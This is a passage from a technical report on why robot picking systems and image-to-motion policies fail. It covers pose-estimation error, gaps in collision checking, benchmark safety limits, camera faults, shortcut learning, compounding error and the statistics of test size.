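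Sapoutzoglou and colleagues estimate that their reference poses deviate from the measured depth by up to 12 mm in one set of images and about 5 mm in another, so their benchmark can't confirm millimetre accuracy. It does show that results depend heavily on the part, since the best method scored 0.78 on the easiest object in the first set and 0.31 on a thin, reflective one.

The bin-picking competition measured pose errors without hand-made reference poses. The organisers fixed a part to the gripper, moved the arm to many positions, and averaged the network's own estimates of how the part sat in the gripper. They measured how far each estimate was from that average. This penalises inconsistency, but if a network always places a part 3 mm too far along the part's own axis, the average contains the same 3 mm and the measured error is zero.

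Scoring with tighter tolerances doesn't reliably identify the best system, either. On ten new parts, one of Huang and colleagues' methods scored 0.54 under the millimetre rules and another scored 0.31. When the organisers ran the entries on a real robot, the method that had scored 0.31 came first and the one that had scored 0.54 came third. Huang and colleagues think that finding more of the parts mattered more in the robot test than estimating each part's position precisely. The organisers published only the ranking, so outsiders can't tell how many grasps failed or whether anything collided. Huang and colleagues still conclude that their methods aren't accurate enough for practical use in industry.

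### Why a correct planner can cause a collision

A motion planner searches for a path along which the arm touches nothing in the planner's model of the scene. Even a faultless planner can guarantee only that the path is free of collisions in that model.

Pickalo's model contains the CAD shapes of recognised parts at their estimated poses, the table and bin at positions measured during set-up, and voxels, small cubes that mark where the depth image shows something else. The Mercedes-Benz system from Töper and colleagues uses similar information, but it detects the bin instead of relying on a stored position.

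A depth camera measures only the nearest surface in each direction. If the system recognises a part, the CAD model supplies the surfaces the camera can't measure. An unrecognised object appears only as a thin shell, and a planner that treats unmeasured space as free may route a finger through the object's hidden side. A planner that treats all hidden space as occupied would reject many good grasps, because nearly everything below the top layer of a full bin is hidden. If the depth image has a hole where the object lies, even the shell is missing. Tarsi and colleagues report that better depth images reduced collisions with objects that their system had not seen.

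Engineers also relax some collision checks on purpose. Pickalo, for instance, lets the fingers brush against neighbouring parts on the way to a grasp and applies a strict check only to the table and bin. The software represents a spanner left in the bin only as a group of voxels, so it checks the spanner as leniently as the parts. If someone sets the bin down a centimetre from its stored position, the strict check still applies to the stored position, and the real wall gets only the lenient check.

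Once the robot has gripped a part, the planner has to account for how far the part sticks out from the gripper. An error in the pose estimated before the grasp carries over into this calculation, and any slip in the gripper adds to the error. If a network proposed the grasp without a CAD model, the software may have no estimate of how far the part hangs below the fingers. Töper and colleagues add that such methods can't detect entangled parts. The robot may then lift a second, unplanned part hanging from the first.

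### Learned collision checks and planners

A planner may test thousands of arm positions before it finds a path, and each test compares the shapes of the arm's segments with everything nearby. A learned model can approximate the result of each test much faster. In *Rule-Based Interpretable AI for Concurrent Collision Detection in Industrial Robot Manipulators*, Jafarian, Zare and colleagues (2026) put a simulated six-joint arm in 300,000 random positions and used a physics simulator to record which ones collided, which took about eight hours. They trained a model on half of the positions and condensed it into 23 rules about joint angles. One rule predicts a collision if the second joint is below −90 degrees and the third is above 45, because the upper arm then reaches an obstacle behind the robot.

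The rules take about four microseconds per position, around 23,000 times faster than the simulator. Jafarian and colleagues acknowledge that this figure overstates the rules' speed advantage, because they had not optimised their simulator set-up, which ran only 625 checks a minute. A well-tuned conventional checker would narrow the gap considerably.

The rules give some false warnings and miss some collisions. When Jafarian and colleagues set them to catch most collisions, about one warning in three was false. A false warning makes the planner reject a usable position and lose some time. A missed collision, or false negative, can damage the arm. Jafarian and colleagues give no rate for missed collisions, but report that these cluster where the clearance is small.

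The paths a planner chooses often have thin clearances, because short paths tend to pass close to obstacles. The planner also discards every position the checker flags and keeps the rest, including any the checker wrongly approved. The checker's accuracy on random arm positions is therefore likely to overstate its accuracy on the paths the robot takes.

The usual remedy, which Jafarian and colleagues also recommend, is to use the learned checker as a first filter and then run an exact geometric check on the finished path. This keeps most of the speed gain, because the slow check runs only on that path, not on every position the planner considered. If the exact check finds a collision, the planner searches for another path.

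Learning can also be used in less risky ways. *Learning-Accelerated Narrow-Phase Collision Detection via Check Ordering for Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) uses it to choose the order of the collision checks. As long as every check is exact and none is skipped, a bad prediction wastes time but can't cause a collision to be missed. *Toward Generalist Neural Motion Planners for Robotic Manipulators* (2026) surveys other networks that guide the search, for example by predicting the narrow places a path must pass through, or that propose a complete path. A proposed path needs the same exact check, and a conventional planner can take over if the path fails.

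An exact check removes the learned planner's errors but not the cameras', because it uses the same model of the scene as the planner. The 23 rules also describe one fixed work cell, so engineers have to generate them again whenever the cell changes. The rules could cover the table and the frame around the robot, but not a heap of parts that shifts with every pick.

### One error from camera to impact

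This example is invented, but each step follows from how these systems work. A 400 mm bracket is made of polished steel, and reflections leave holes in the depth image at both ends. The segmentation network marks the whole bracket correctly, but only the middle 100 mm has usable 3D points, so ICP fits the CAD model to that stretch. If the measured distances drift by 5 mm across it, the fitted model tilts by about 3 degrees.

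The software's checks don't reveal the error. The model lines up well with the measured points, and the holes contain no points that would show the mismatch. Pickalo's test for impossible poses compares distances from the camera, which hardly change when a part turns about its centre. A second viewpoint might give the correct orientation, but the software treats two estimates within 10 degrees as a match, so it would average them, leaving an error of 1.5 degrees.

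Neighbouring parts block the middle of the bracket, so the best remaining grasp is at one end. The planner places the gripper there in its model and finds 5 mm of free space on each side. The real metal is 10 mm from its modelled position, but the depth image has a hole where the metal actually is, so no voxels mark it. An exact check of the path also finds no collision.

The robot lowers its arm without taking another picture, and a finger hits the end of the bracket. The impact may bend the bracket or the finger, or the controller may detect the resistance and stop the arm. The bracket could also tip and slide between the fingers. The gripper then closes on something of roughly the right width, and the robot registers a successful grasp. If the bracket sits 3 degrees from its planned angle, its far end, 400 mm from the fingers, is about 20 mm from its planned position and may hit the wall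 of the bin as the robot lifts it out.

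## How do policies that turn images straight into motion fail?

A policy can drop parts and hit things just as a modular system can, but the cause is harder to find because there are no intermediate results to check. Researchers therefore study policies mainly by running them many times and recording what the robot does. They do most of this work in simulation, where they can run thousands of trials at little expense and without breaking anything.

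### What the standard benchmarks count

In LIBERO, the most widely used simulated benchmark, a robot arm works at a table. Its four standard sets contain ten tasks each, such as placing a bowl on a plate, putting groceries in a basket or sliding a wine bottle into a rack. The longest tasks have two steps, such as turning on a stove and then setting a coffee pot on it. RoboCasa simulates whole kitchens, where an arm on a mobile base opens drawers, presses a microwave's start button and moves items between counters and cabinets. In both benchmarks, a program checks whether the scene reaches the goal state before time runs out.

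By this measure, policies have nearly solved LIBERO. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 policies on it. Fifteen succeeded in more than 90% of rollouts, and the best succeeded in 97.9%. According to *LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), some recent work leaves out LIBERO scores because the tasks are too easy for the scores to distinguish between models. *SafeVLA-Bench* also tested nine policies on RoboCasa, which is harder. They succeeded between 32% and 82% of the time, and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 did best.

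The goal check doesn't cover what happens on the way, so a rollout counts as a success even if the arm sweeps a salt shaker off the counter while delivering a bowl to the right place.

### Successful but unsafe

Fan and colleagues measured what the goal check leaves out. They kept the tasks, starting positions and success rules of both benchmarks and recorded forces, positions and joint loads 20 times a second. They then compared the recordings with limits from eight families of constraints:

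| What the software monitors | Limit |
|---|---|
| Force between the arm and furniture | 200 N |
| Force between a held object and furniture | 200 N |
| Largest contact force anywhere | 200 N |
| Movement of an object that isn't part of the task | 5 mm |
| Tilt of an object during transport | 15° |
| Downward slip of a gripped object | 2 cm |
| Torque in any arm joint | 87 N·m |
| Contact between parts of the arm | None allowed |

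A limit applies only where it makes sense. The wine bottle has to tilt by about 60 degrees to enter the rack, so the tilt limit is switched off for that task. For each limit *τ* that does apply, the software compares the measured signal *s* with the limit at every time step *t* and keeps the smallest margin:

$$\rho = \min_t \,(\tau - s(t))$$

If *ρ* is negative for any limit, the rollout is unsafe. A single contact of 230 N gives a margin of −30 N, so the rollout is unsafe even if the arm touches nothing else.

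Even the fifteen LIBERO policies with success rates above 90% broke at least one limit in 18 to 28% of rollouts. In the kitchens, between 38 and 56% of each policy's *successful* rollouts were unsafe. A higher success rate didn't make the successful rollouts safer. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded almost twice as often as the weakest policy in its test group (82% against 43%), but about 46% of each policy's successes were unsafe. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 still completed more tasks safely (44% of all rollouts against 23%) because it completed more tasks overall.

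Excessive force was the most common problem, occurring in 12% of LIBERO rollouts and 40% of kitchen rollouts. Carried objects also tilted too far in 47% of the kitchen rollouts where tilt mattered. The force peaks typically lasted one time step (0.05 seconds) in LIBERO and four in the kitchens, with little build-up beforehand. This leaves a failure detector almost no time to react to the force itself.

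Fan and colleagues suggest that policies behave this way because neither training nor evaluation penalises an unsafe route to the goal. Training brings a policy's output closer to recorded motions, and a 5 mm error counts the same whether the gripper is in open space or next to a cabinet. To test whether a different training signal would help, they ran 1,600 rollouts of a policy called π0.5 on LIBERO tasks. They formed 607 pairs of successful rollouts, each with one safe and one unsafe rollout from the same starting position, and trained the policy to prefer the safe one. The share of safe rollouts rose from 85.0% to 90.8% on average over three training runs, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. So some of the unsafe behaviour is avoidable, at least in a simulator that can measure every contact.

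Staying within these limits in simulation doesn't establish that a real robot is safe. The 200 N figure comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work near people, which limits the force of contact with the human body. The simulations contain no people, and Fan and colleagues use the figure as a general stand-in for harmful contact. A force of 200 N, roughly the weight of 20 kg, might leave a steel cabinet unmarked but could crush a light cardboard box. The simulator also smooths out brief impacts, so its peak forces depend partly on the software. The torque limit is the rating of the arm's four strongest joints. The wrist joints are rated for only 12 N·m, so the check can miss an overloaded wrist. None of the eight families covers heat, spilled liquid or distance from a person.

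The results also depend on where the limits are set. Raising the force limit to 500 N reduces the average share of unsafe successes in the kitchens from 46% to 26%, and lowering it to 100 N increases the share to 71%. In one task, moving an item from a drawer to the counter, every success by every policy broke a limit, which suggests a problem with the task or the limit. Even when Fan and colleagues relaxed the force, movement, tilt and torque limits together, by factors of two to ten, 19% of kitchen successes were still unsafe, compared with 2.4% on LIBERO.

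They also tested a cheap real arm, but could judge only two of the eight families from the video. The arm succeeded in 26 of 40 attempts to put a package in a box. In four of those 26, it moved a neighbouring object or let the package slip.

### Carrying on after a mistake

Benchmark rollouts start from an orderly scene. Liu and colleagues tested whether policies could still finish LIBERO tasks from 2,178 situations in which a policy had already made a mistake. OpenVLA-OFT, the later version of OpenVLA that outputs several motions at once, succeeds in 94 to 98% of ordinary LIBERO rollouts, depending on the set of tasks, but it succeeded in only 16 to 33% of rollouts from these failure states.

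Recovery depended heavily on the kind of mistake. OpenVLA-OFT recovered 39 to 57% of the time when the gripper had missed and the object was still in place, but only 0 to 9% of the time when the mistake had moved another object into the way and the robot had to clear it first. These figures somewhat exaggerate the weakness, because they include only situations in which carrying on as before would not complete the task. Even so, when Liu and colleagues added 3,184 recoveries recorded by human operators to OpenVLA-OFT's training data, its results improved by only about one to four percentage points.

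Shorter action chunks helped more consistently. Recovery rates fell as chunks grew from four motions to 32, probably because the policy then receives new images less often. Liu and colleagues also found that performance kept declining after the first mistake. Repeated attempts may push the scene further from the training data, which is called compounding error.

This matters for damage as well as productivity. Across both benchmarks, Fan and colleagues found that the robot broke a limit in 58% of failed rollouts and 22% of successful ones. Some of those collisions may have caused the failure, but a policy that keeps moving after a mistake also has more chances to hit something.

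### Black images and frozen images

A policy can also fail because its input is wrong. A worker's hand may cover a camera, or a broken connection may cause the software to receive the last image repeatedly. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) simulated both faults on LIBERO with Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T. Each policy had one camera overlooking the scene and another on the robot's wrist, and each test blacked out or froze the image from one camera while the other worked normally. Suh and colleagues trained versions of both policies with and without proprioception.

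The table shows the results for π0.5 with proprioception, with 150 rollouts per condition. The fault was present from the start of each rollout, except in the last column, which comes from separate runs where it began after the gripper had closed. "Sustained force" means more than 100 N for at least a quarter of a second.

| Camera fault | Success | Another object moved over 2 cm | Sustained force | Joint exceeded speed limit | Object dropped |
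|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Scene camera black | 23.3% | 14.0% | 1.3% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Scene camera frozen | 2.7% | 39.3% | 36.7% | 85.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrist camera black | 21.3% | 5.3% | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0% | 42.7% | 36.0% | 38.0% | 2.0% |

The robot usually fails whether the image is black or frozen, but a frozen image makes it far more likely to disturb its surroundings and press hard against something. The same was true of GR00T. A joint exceeded its speed limit in 82.0% of rollouts when the wrist image was frozen, compared with 3.3% when it was black.

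On average over three sets of LIBERO tasks, losing the wrist camera reduced success more than losing the scene camera. To find out why, Suh and colleagues made objects invisible to one camera at a time. Without proprioception, hiding objects from the scene camera reduced success to 36% for π0.5 and 57% for GR00T. Hiding them from the wrist camera reduced it to almost zero, although the scene camera still showed them. Adding proprioception didn't help in that case, because it gives the policy the arm's position but not the objects' positions.

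Proprioception did help the robot keep hold of objects. When the wrist image went black after the gripper had closed, π0.5 dropped the object in 4.0% of rollouts with proprioception and 28.7% without it. For GR00T, the rates were 6.7% and 42.7%. Without proprioception, these policies also tended to close the gripper too early when the wrist image was black. The smaller differences in the table's last column are less certain, since 4.0% and 2.0% correspond to six and three drops.

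### Why a frozen image is worse than a black one

A likely explanation is how the commands themselves changed. Suh and colleagues compared the direction of commands given with a frozen wrist image to the direction of commands in a normal rollout, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction. The typical value was at least 0.99 for the first second, but close to zero between 2.5 and 4 seconds.

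A frozen image looks normal but is out of date. Suppose it shows the gripper 10 cm to the left of a bowl, and each action chunk moves the gripper 2 cm to the right. The first five chunks correctly bring the gripper to the bowl, but the image still shows a 10 cm gap, so the policy may keep commanding moves to the right. Without new images, the policy can't correct the motion, and the arm can continue until it hits something or approaches the end of a joint's range.

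A black image contains no such gap to close. Both policies also issued smaller movement commands on average when an image was black than in normal operation, which may limit the harm. Smaller commands can't be the whole explanation, because π0.5's commands were about as small with a frozen wrist image as with a black one. The difference there probably comes from where the commands sent the arm. Proprioception doesn't reliably break the loop. When the wrist image was frozen, π0.5 touched the wrong objects in 19.5% of time steps with proprioception and 12.6% without it.

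### Repairs that raise success and contact together

Suh and colleagues tried two repairs. For the first, they retrained π0.5 with one camera's image blacked out in 20% of the training examples. Training with a black scene image raised success with that fault from 22% to 94%, and even raised success with a frozen scene image from 3% to 53%. In the version without proprioception, training with a black wrist image raised success with that fault from 0% to 56%, but also raised the share of time steps with unintended contact from 0.4% to 3.5%, compared with 2.3% in normal operation.

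The second repair needs no retraining. When an image is entirely black or exactly repeats the previous one, the software replaces the network's internal representation of it with an average over many normal images. For π0.5 with a black scene camera, this raised success from 23% to 65%, but the share of rollouts in which the robot displaced another object also rose, from 6.7% to 13.3%. With a frozen scene camera, success rose from 6% to 68% and the robot displaced other objects less often.

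The contrast probably arises because the two faults cause different kinds of failure. A robot with a black image fails partly by doing too little, so a repair that gets it moving again brings more successes but also more chances to hit things while the camera's view is still missing. Some extra contact comes with doing the task, since even normal rollouts involve a little. A robot with a frozen image is already moving too much in the wrong direction, so removing the outdated picture both increases successes and reduces contact.

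Timing also matters. When the wrist camera went black around the moment of grasping, replacement reduced success from 77% to 51%. The rule that triggers replacement is simple code that engineers could use to stop the arm instead, although stopping is also risky if the robot is holding something.

### The same faults on a real arm

Suh and colleagues repeated the test with π0.5 on a real WidowX arm that had to put a block in a bowl, with ten trials per condition. It succeeded ten times with working cameras, nine times with a black scene image and five times with a frozen one. It never succeeded when the wrist camera's image was black or frozen. In two of the nine successes with the black scene image, the robot touched something it shouldn't have, which it never did with working cameras. Without proprioception, it failed every trial with a faulty scene camera.

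Ten trials are enough to show that the wrist camera is essential for this task, but too few to measure the difference between nine successes and five. Unlike the simulated arm, the real arm didn't consistently move closer to its joint limits when an image froze. Its controller capped the size of each movement and stopped the joints one degree short of their limits, so the policy had less freedom to produce extreme motion. Conventional code of this kind works whatever the policy outputs, but it can't distinguish a bowl from a person nearby.

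### Success rates on real robots

Policies can also fail on real robots when every camera works. Hochedel and Lalonde adapted OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT to a UR5e, an arm common in industry. The models looked promising in offline tests but moved unstably when they controlled the arm. Hochedel and Lalonde attribute this largely to how the data, model and robot were connected, including mismatches in coordinate frames, timing and image processing. If the training data describe a movement relative to the gripper and the controller applies it relative to the robot's base, a correct prediction sends the arm in the wrong direction. LIBERO scores don't measure such errors because the simulator's connections already work.

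Larger companies do better, but results vary widely by task. *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, from humanoid.guide, gives the company's own figures for an earlier model. A humanoid robot picked objects up from a shelf in 76% of attempts, from a table in 68% and from the floor in 46%. With a more dexterous hand, it unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time. A pair of arms with simple grippers succeeded 74% of the time on general pick-and-place tasks.

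A model can be nearly dependable at one household task and fail about half the time at another. Gemini Robotics 2.5, released in November 2026, improved on an earlier baseline across more than 200 tasks. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that success rose from 0 to 93% at closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% at taking down a hanging cup, and from 0 to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

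The trial at Mercedes-Benz is the closest of these to industrial use. According to 凤凰网, humanoid robots made by the American company Apptronik sorted metal brackets with a success rate of 96%. The modular Pickalo system achieved a similar rate, 96.3%, in its 30-minute runs, but the robots, the parts and probably the definitions of success differ.

### What 96% means over a shift

Suppose a robot handles a bracket every 30 seconds. In an eight-hour shift it handles 960, and at a 96% success rate about 38 fail, or one every twelve or thirteen minutes. At Pickalo's pace of 600 picks an hour, it would fail 192 times per shift.

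What the 96% means also depends on what counts as one attempt. If an attempt is a single bracket and the production line needs sets of ten, only about two sets in three will be free of errors (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). If an attempt is a complete set of ten, the robot gets about 99.6% of individual brackets right.

Retries could remove many of these failures, but only if the robot notices that it has failed. If second attempts also succeeded 96% of the time, whatever caused the first failure, only one or two of the 960 brackets would still be in the wrong place at the end of the shift. Second attempts would probably succeed less often than that, because a bracket that is badly placed for the first attempt is often badly placed for the second, and the results from Liu and colleagues suggest that policies do much worse after a mistake.

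The 96% is also uncertain, because the number of attempts is unknown. With 24 successes in 25 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 99%, or 7 to 188 failures in the imagined shift. With 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, the range would be about 95% to 97%.

Damage takes even longer to measure because it is rarer. Amazon's shelf-stocking robots damaged 0.24% of items, or about two in a shift of 960 items. To be 95% confident that another robot's damage rate is below that level, its operators would need about 1,250 consecutive attempts without damage. They would also have to inspect the parts and everything around them, since a success rate doesn't measure damage.

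## Why are these failures hard to foresee?

A robot can pass every test before installation and still fail afterwards in ways nobody expected. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) writes that open-ended variability, distribution shift and compounding errors undermine trained policies in use. Failures are also hard to foresee because of the physics of contact, the way programs pass results to each other and the small size of most tests, all of which affect modular systems too.

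### Shortcut learning

Suppose every training recording of "put the cup on the left" shows a blue towel on the table, and no recording of "put the cup on the right" does. A policy can then match all the recordings by reacting to the towel and ignoring the instruction. Researchers call this shortcut learning, which means that a model relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but is irrelevant to the task.

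Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, ran this experiment on a real two-armed robot. In the 200 training recordings, the purple cup always went to the left, with a towel in view, and the green cup always went to the right, on a bare table. They trained two versions of a small VLA model, built on different vision-language models, and both succeeded in every trial that matched the recordings. In another 40 trials per version, the instruction contradicted the scene, for example by asking for the purple cup on the right. One version followed the scene instead of the instruction every time. The other followed the scene in 11 trials and succeeded in 19.

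Both versions would have scored perfectly on an acceptance test run under the training conditions. Choosing a vision-language model with a good reputation wouldn't have helped either. In simulation, the policy built on the model with the highest average benchmark scores rarely succeeded and often took the shortcut.

Robot training data invite shortcuts because of how laboratories collect them. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, analysed 27 collections from Open X-Embodiment, a public pool of over a million robot recordings. Each collection has its own camera positions, backgrounds and small set of tasks, so the background reveals the collection, and the collection narrows down the task. For two collections with nothing in common, Xing and colleagues measure the link between task *u* and viewpoint *v* as

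$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

where 0 means no link and 1 means that the viewpoint gives away the task completely. *C* adds up the variety of tasks and viewpoints inside each collection, in bits. With one task and one viewpoint per collection, *C* is 0 and the link is 1. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each, *C* is 8 and the link falls to a third. Variety alone only weakens the link, and removing it takes collections that share tasks and viewpoints.

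A trial on a real arm supports this. Xing and colleagues trained the policy π0 on two objects, each filmed from its own viewpoint. When they swapped the viewpoints, the policy succeeded 20% of the time. After they added recordings of a third object from both viewpoints, it succeeded 75% of the time. But the wrong kind of variety can do harm. In simulation, success fell to zero when they increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten and gave each task its own.

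A policy can also use an object's usual position as a shortcut. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) reports tests of policies that succeed in 97 to 99% of ordinary LIBERO rollouts. Five of them still succeeded in 85 to 93% of rollouts when the target object was partly or completely masked in the camera images, which suggests that they hardly needed to see it. Success rates fell to between 4 and 22% when the target was moved and a different object was put in its usual place. Adding an object of the target's colour had little effect.

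In *What Matters, When?*, Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller policy on 100 demonstrations per task, and colour mattered much more to it. With three objects of the target's colour in view, it picked the right one only 39% of the time. On a real UR3e arm, it succeeded in 17 and 16 of 20 trials at two tasks on a clear table, but in none of 20 at either task once other objects and containers were present. In *Mask World Model* (2026), an unfamiliar tablecloth reduced one policy's success rate on a real robot to 3.8%, while another policy still succeeded 27.5% of the time. Engineers can therefore expect policies to rely on shortcuts, but they can't infer from one policy which cue another relies on.

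Gerigk and colleagues added a training penalty that makes it harder for the model to recognise the task from the image alone, so that it relies more on the instruction. Success in the contradictory trials rose to 92.5% and 100%. They had tuned the penalty on contradictory trials in simulation, with a different cue, so engineers may not need to know every cue in advance. However, they have tested it only on pairs of tasks, and it lowered some models' success under familiar conditions.

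### Compounding error

A policy learns from recordings in which a competent person or program does the task, so it sees few of the situations that follow a mistake. Once it makes one, it may enter states it has never seen, where further mistakes are more likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much this can cost:

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

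*J* is the average total cost of a rollout with *T* steps, each costing between 0 and 1. The expert is $\pi^*$ and the learned policy is $\hat{\pi}$. The error rate *ε* is the probability that the learned policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over situations that the expert encounters.

With *T* = 100 and *ε* = 0.0001, the bound allows an extra cost of 100² × 0.0001 = 1. Without compounding, the extra cost would be 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01. In both cases, the policy makes a first mistake in about one rollout in 100. If it recovers at once, the mistake affects one step and the average extra cost is 0.01. If the mistake comes at the start and ruins all 100 steps, the average is 1. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) confirms that some problems reach the bound. An engineer who measures *ε*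 on recorded demonstrations therefore knows the eventual cost only to within a factor of 100.

Mistakes compound less when they are easy to undo. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is at most *uTε*, where *u* is the most one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The bound holds if *ε* is measured in situations the policy itself reaches. With *u* = 5 and the same numbers, the extra cost is at most 0.05. Their method, DAgger, runs the policy, asks the expert what it should have done in each situation, adds the answers to the training data and repeats. DAgger helps little when even an expert can't recover, such as after a part has fallen behind a machine.

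Later theoretical results differ by the kind of action. For problems with a limited set of discrete actions, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues that changing the training objective alone can remove the harmful effect of task length. Robot movements are continuous, and the results for continuous actions are worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems that look harmless. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a worst case of 2 to the power of the number of steps. At that rate, an error of a thousandth of a millimetre would reach a metre after 20 steps.

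Real robots seldom behave so badly, partly because their policies output actions in chunks, which slows the growth of errors in both theory and experiments. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* reports that a policy gets the same benefit when it makes a new decision at every step but bases it on an older observation. This casts doubt on the obvious explanation that chunking helps because a policy that makes fewer decisions has fewer chances to go wrong.

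A long chunk limits the growth of small errors but also delays the response to a large one. This delay may be why policies in tests by Liu and colleagues recovered from mistakes less often as chunks grew longer. The chunk length that performs best in ordinary rollouts may therefore be a poor choice after something has gone wrong.

### Contact is discontinuous

A 1 mm error in an arm's position stays at 1 mm while the arm moves through free space, but once the gripper touches something, the same error can lead to a completely different outcome.

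Imagine two narrow fingertips closing horizontally on a round bar 20 mm in diameter. If they meet it exactly at mid-height, they push straight into the surface. If they are too high by a distance *d*, they push at an angle to the surface, and the bar stays put only while that angle lies inside the friction cone. For a bar of radius *R*, this requires

$$\frac{d}{R} \le \sin(\arctan \mu)$$

With a friction coefficient *μ* of 0.2, the limit is 1.96 mm. The gripper holds the bar at 1.9 mm but squeezes it out at 2.0 mm.

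If the height errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 mm, about 5% of grasps exceed the limit. Halving the standard deviation reduces that to about one in 11,000. Failures also depend on friction. Raising *μ* from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the limit to 2.9 mm, and with the original 1 mm standard deviation only 0.4% of grasps fail. A film of oil that lowered *μ* back to 0.2 would make failures about twelve times as frequent, with no change in the software and perhaps none in the image.

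This calculation is simplified, since real fingertips have width and often soft pads, which widen the margin. In experiments, a change of shape seems to matter mainly when it moves the grasp past a limit like the one above. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), a policy still succeeded 90.7% of the time with a reshaped bowl that it could grip in much the same way, but success dropped sharply where the new shape required different contact. In *LIBERO-VPro*, tapering, twisting or otherwise deforming objects lowered the policies' success rates by only 10 to 17 percentage points on average.

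### Errors pass from one step to the next

In a modular system, each program largely treats the previous program's result as correct. A pose network passes on six numbers, usually without the other poses that fit the image almost as well, so the grasp planner can't avoid grasps that would fail if one of those were correct.

Testing each program separately doesn't show how often their weaknesses coincide. Suppose 10% of pose estimates for the 400 mm bracket from the earlier example are wrong by 3 degrees, and the planner chooses an end grip for 20% of brackets. The error matters only when the robot grips an end. If the error and the end grip are unrelated, they coincide in 2% of picks. But a crowded bin can cause both, by hiding most of the bracket from the camera and blocking access to its middle. They could then coincide in as many as 10% of picks, and only a test of the whole system would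 show how often they do.

Chavan and colleagues measured how an early error affects later steps, although they studied a single policy rather than separate programs. In the test with three objects of the target's colour, the policy picked the right object 39.2% of the time. After a correct pick, it lifted the object 93.8% of the time, and after a correct lift, it placed the object properly 95.5% of the time. When the distractors were two containers shaped like the right one, it picked correctly 97.5% of the time but then placed the object correctly only 33.9% of the time. The robot could still carry out the movements, but it applied them to the wrong object or container.

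### Rare failures and the size of tests

If a robot fails in a fraction *p* of independent trials, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a perfect test result leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 trials without a failure, a robot's failure rate could still be almost 1%. At that rate, a robot that handles 960 brackets per shift would fail nine or ten times a shift. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or 250 hours at 30 seconds per trial. Academic tests on real robots are far smaller. In *LIBERO-VPro*, one policy succeeded in all ten trials of a pick-and-place task under normal conditions, but its failure rate could still be as high as 26%.

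The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, and they often aren't. If 300 trials consist of 30 arrangements of parts, repeated ten times each, and the outcome depends only on the arrangement, they provide no more information than 30 trials. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 9.5%. Even independent trials only limit the failure rate under the conditions tested, so a thousand successes with dry parts don't limit the failure rate with oily ones.

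### Automated searches for failures

A simulator can run many more trials than a laboratory, and software can choose the scenes. In *VLATest*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) built a program that generates scenes at random. Its ten settings include the type, position and orientation of both the target objects and other objects, the number of other objects, the brightness of the light, and the camera's position and orientation. The program rejects impossible combinations, such as an apple inside a drinks can, then runs the policy and checks the result automatically.

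Wang, Zhou and colleagues generated 18,604 scenes to test robot policies. The policies date from 2022 to 2024, and the best completed the simplest task only 34% of the time, so the scores are now mostly outdated. Their method of changing one setting in scenes that a policy had already passed is likely to stay useful for longer. Across 1,434 such scenes, the policies still passed 61% on average after the brightness changed, and 34% after the camera moved slightly.

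Random scenes waste effort, since many are easy and others expose the same weakness again. Liao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLAMotor*, start with a pool of scenes from VLATest and choose among them before running any. For each scene, their program records the policy's internal representation just before it outputs a motion, and finds the training examples with the most similar representations. For policies with continuous outputs, it then calculates how well those examples support the proposed action *a*:

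$$S = \frac{\sum_j w_j \, e^{-\lVert a - a_j \rVert^2 / \gamma}}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = e^{-d_j/\tau}$$

Here $a_j$ is the expert's action in training example *j*, and $d_j$ is that example's distance from the new scene. The constants *γ* and *τ* set how quickly support decreases with differences in action and scene. Support near 1 means the expert did almost the same thing in similar scenes. The program selects scenes with low support, discards near-duplicates and runs the rest.

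The policies failed in 1,108 of the 1,200 scenes that VLAMotor chose (92%), but they fail in most scenes anyway. In a direct comparison on two of the policies, the failure rate was 90% with selected scenes and 84% with random ones. The selected scenes were also more varied. This kind of search would be more useful for a policy that rarely fails, because random scenes would expose almost no failures, but Liao and colleagues haven't tested it on one.

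Liao and colleagues tested whether the results carry over to reality by recreating 80 simulated scenes with a real arm. The original π0.5 policy failed in all 80, which would match any prediction of failure, so this result can't show that the simulator predicts *which* real scenes cause failure. After training on corrected versions of its simulated failures, the policy succeeded in 59% of new simulated scenes and 57.5% of the real ones. The overall rates match well, but they don't report whether the same scenes failed in both.

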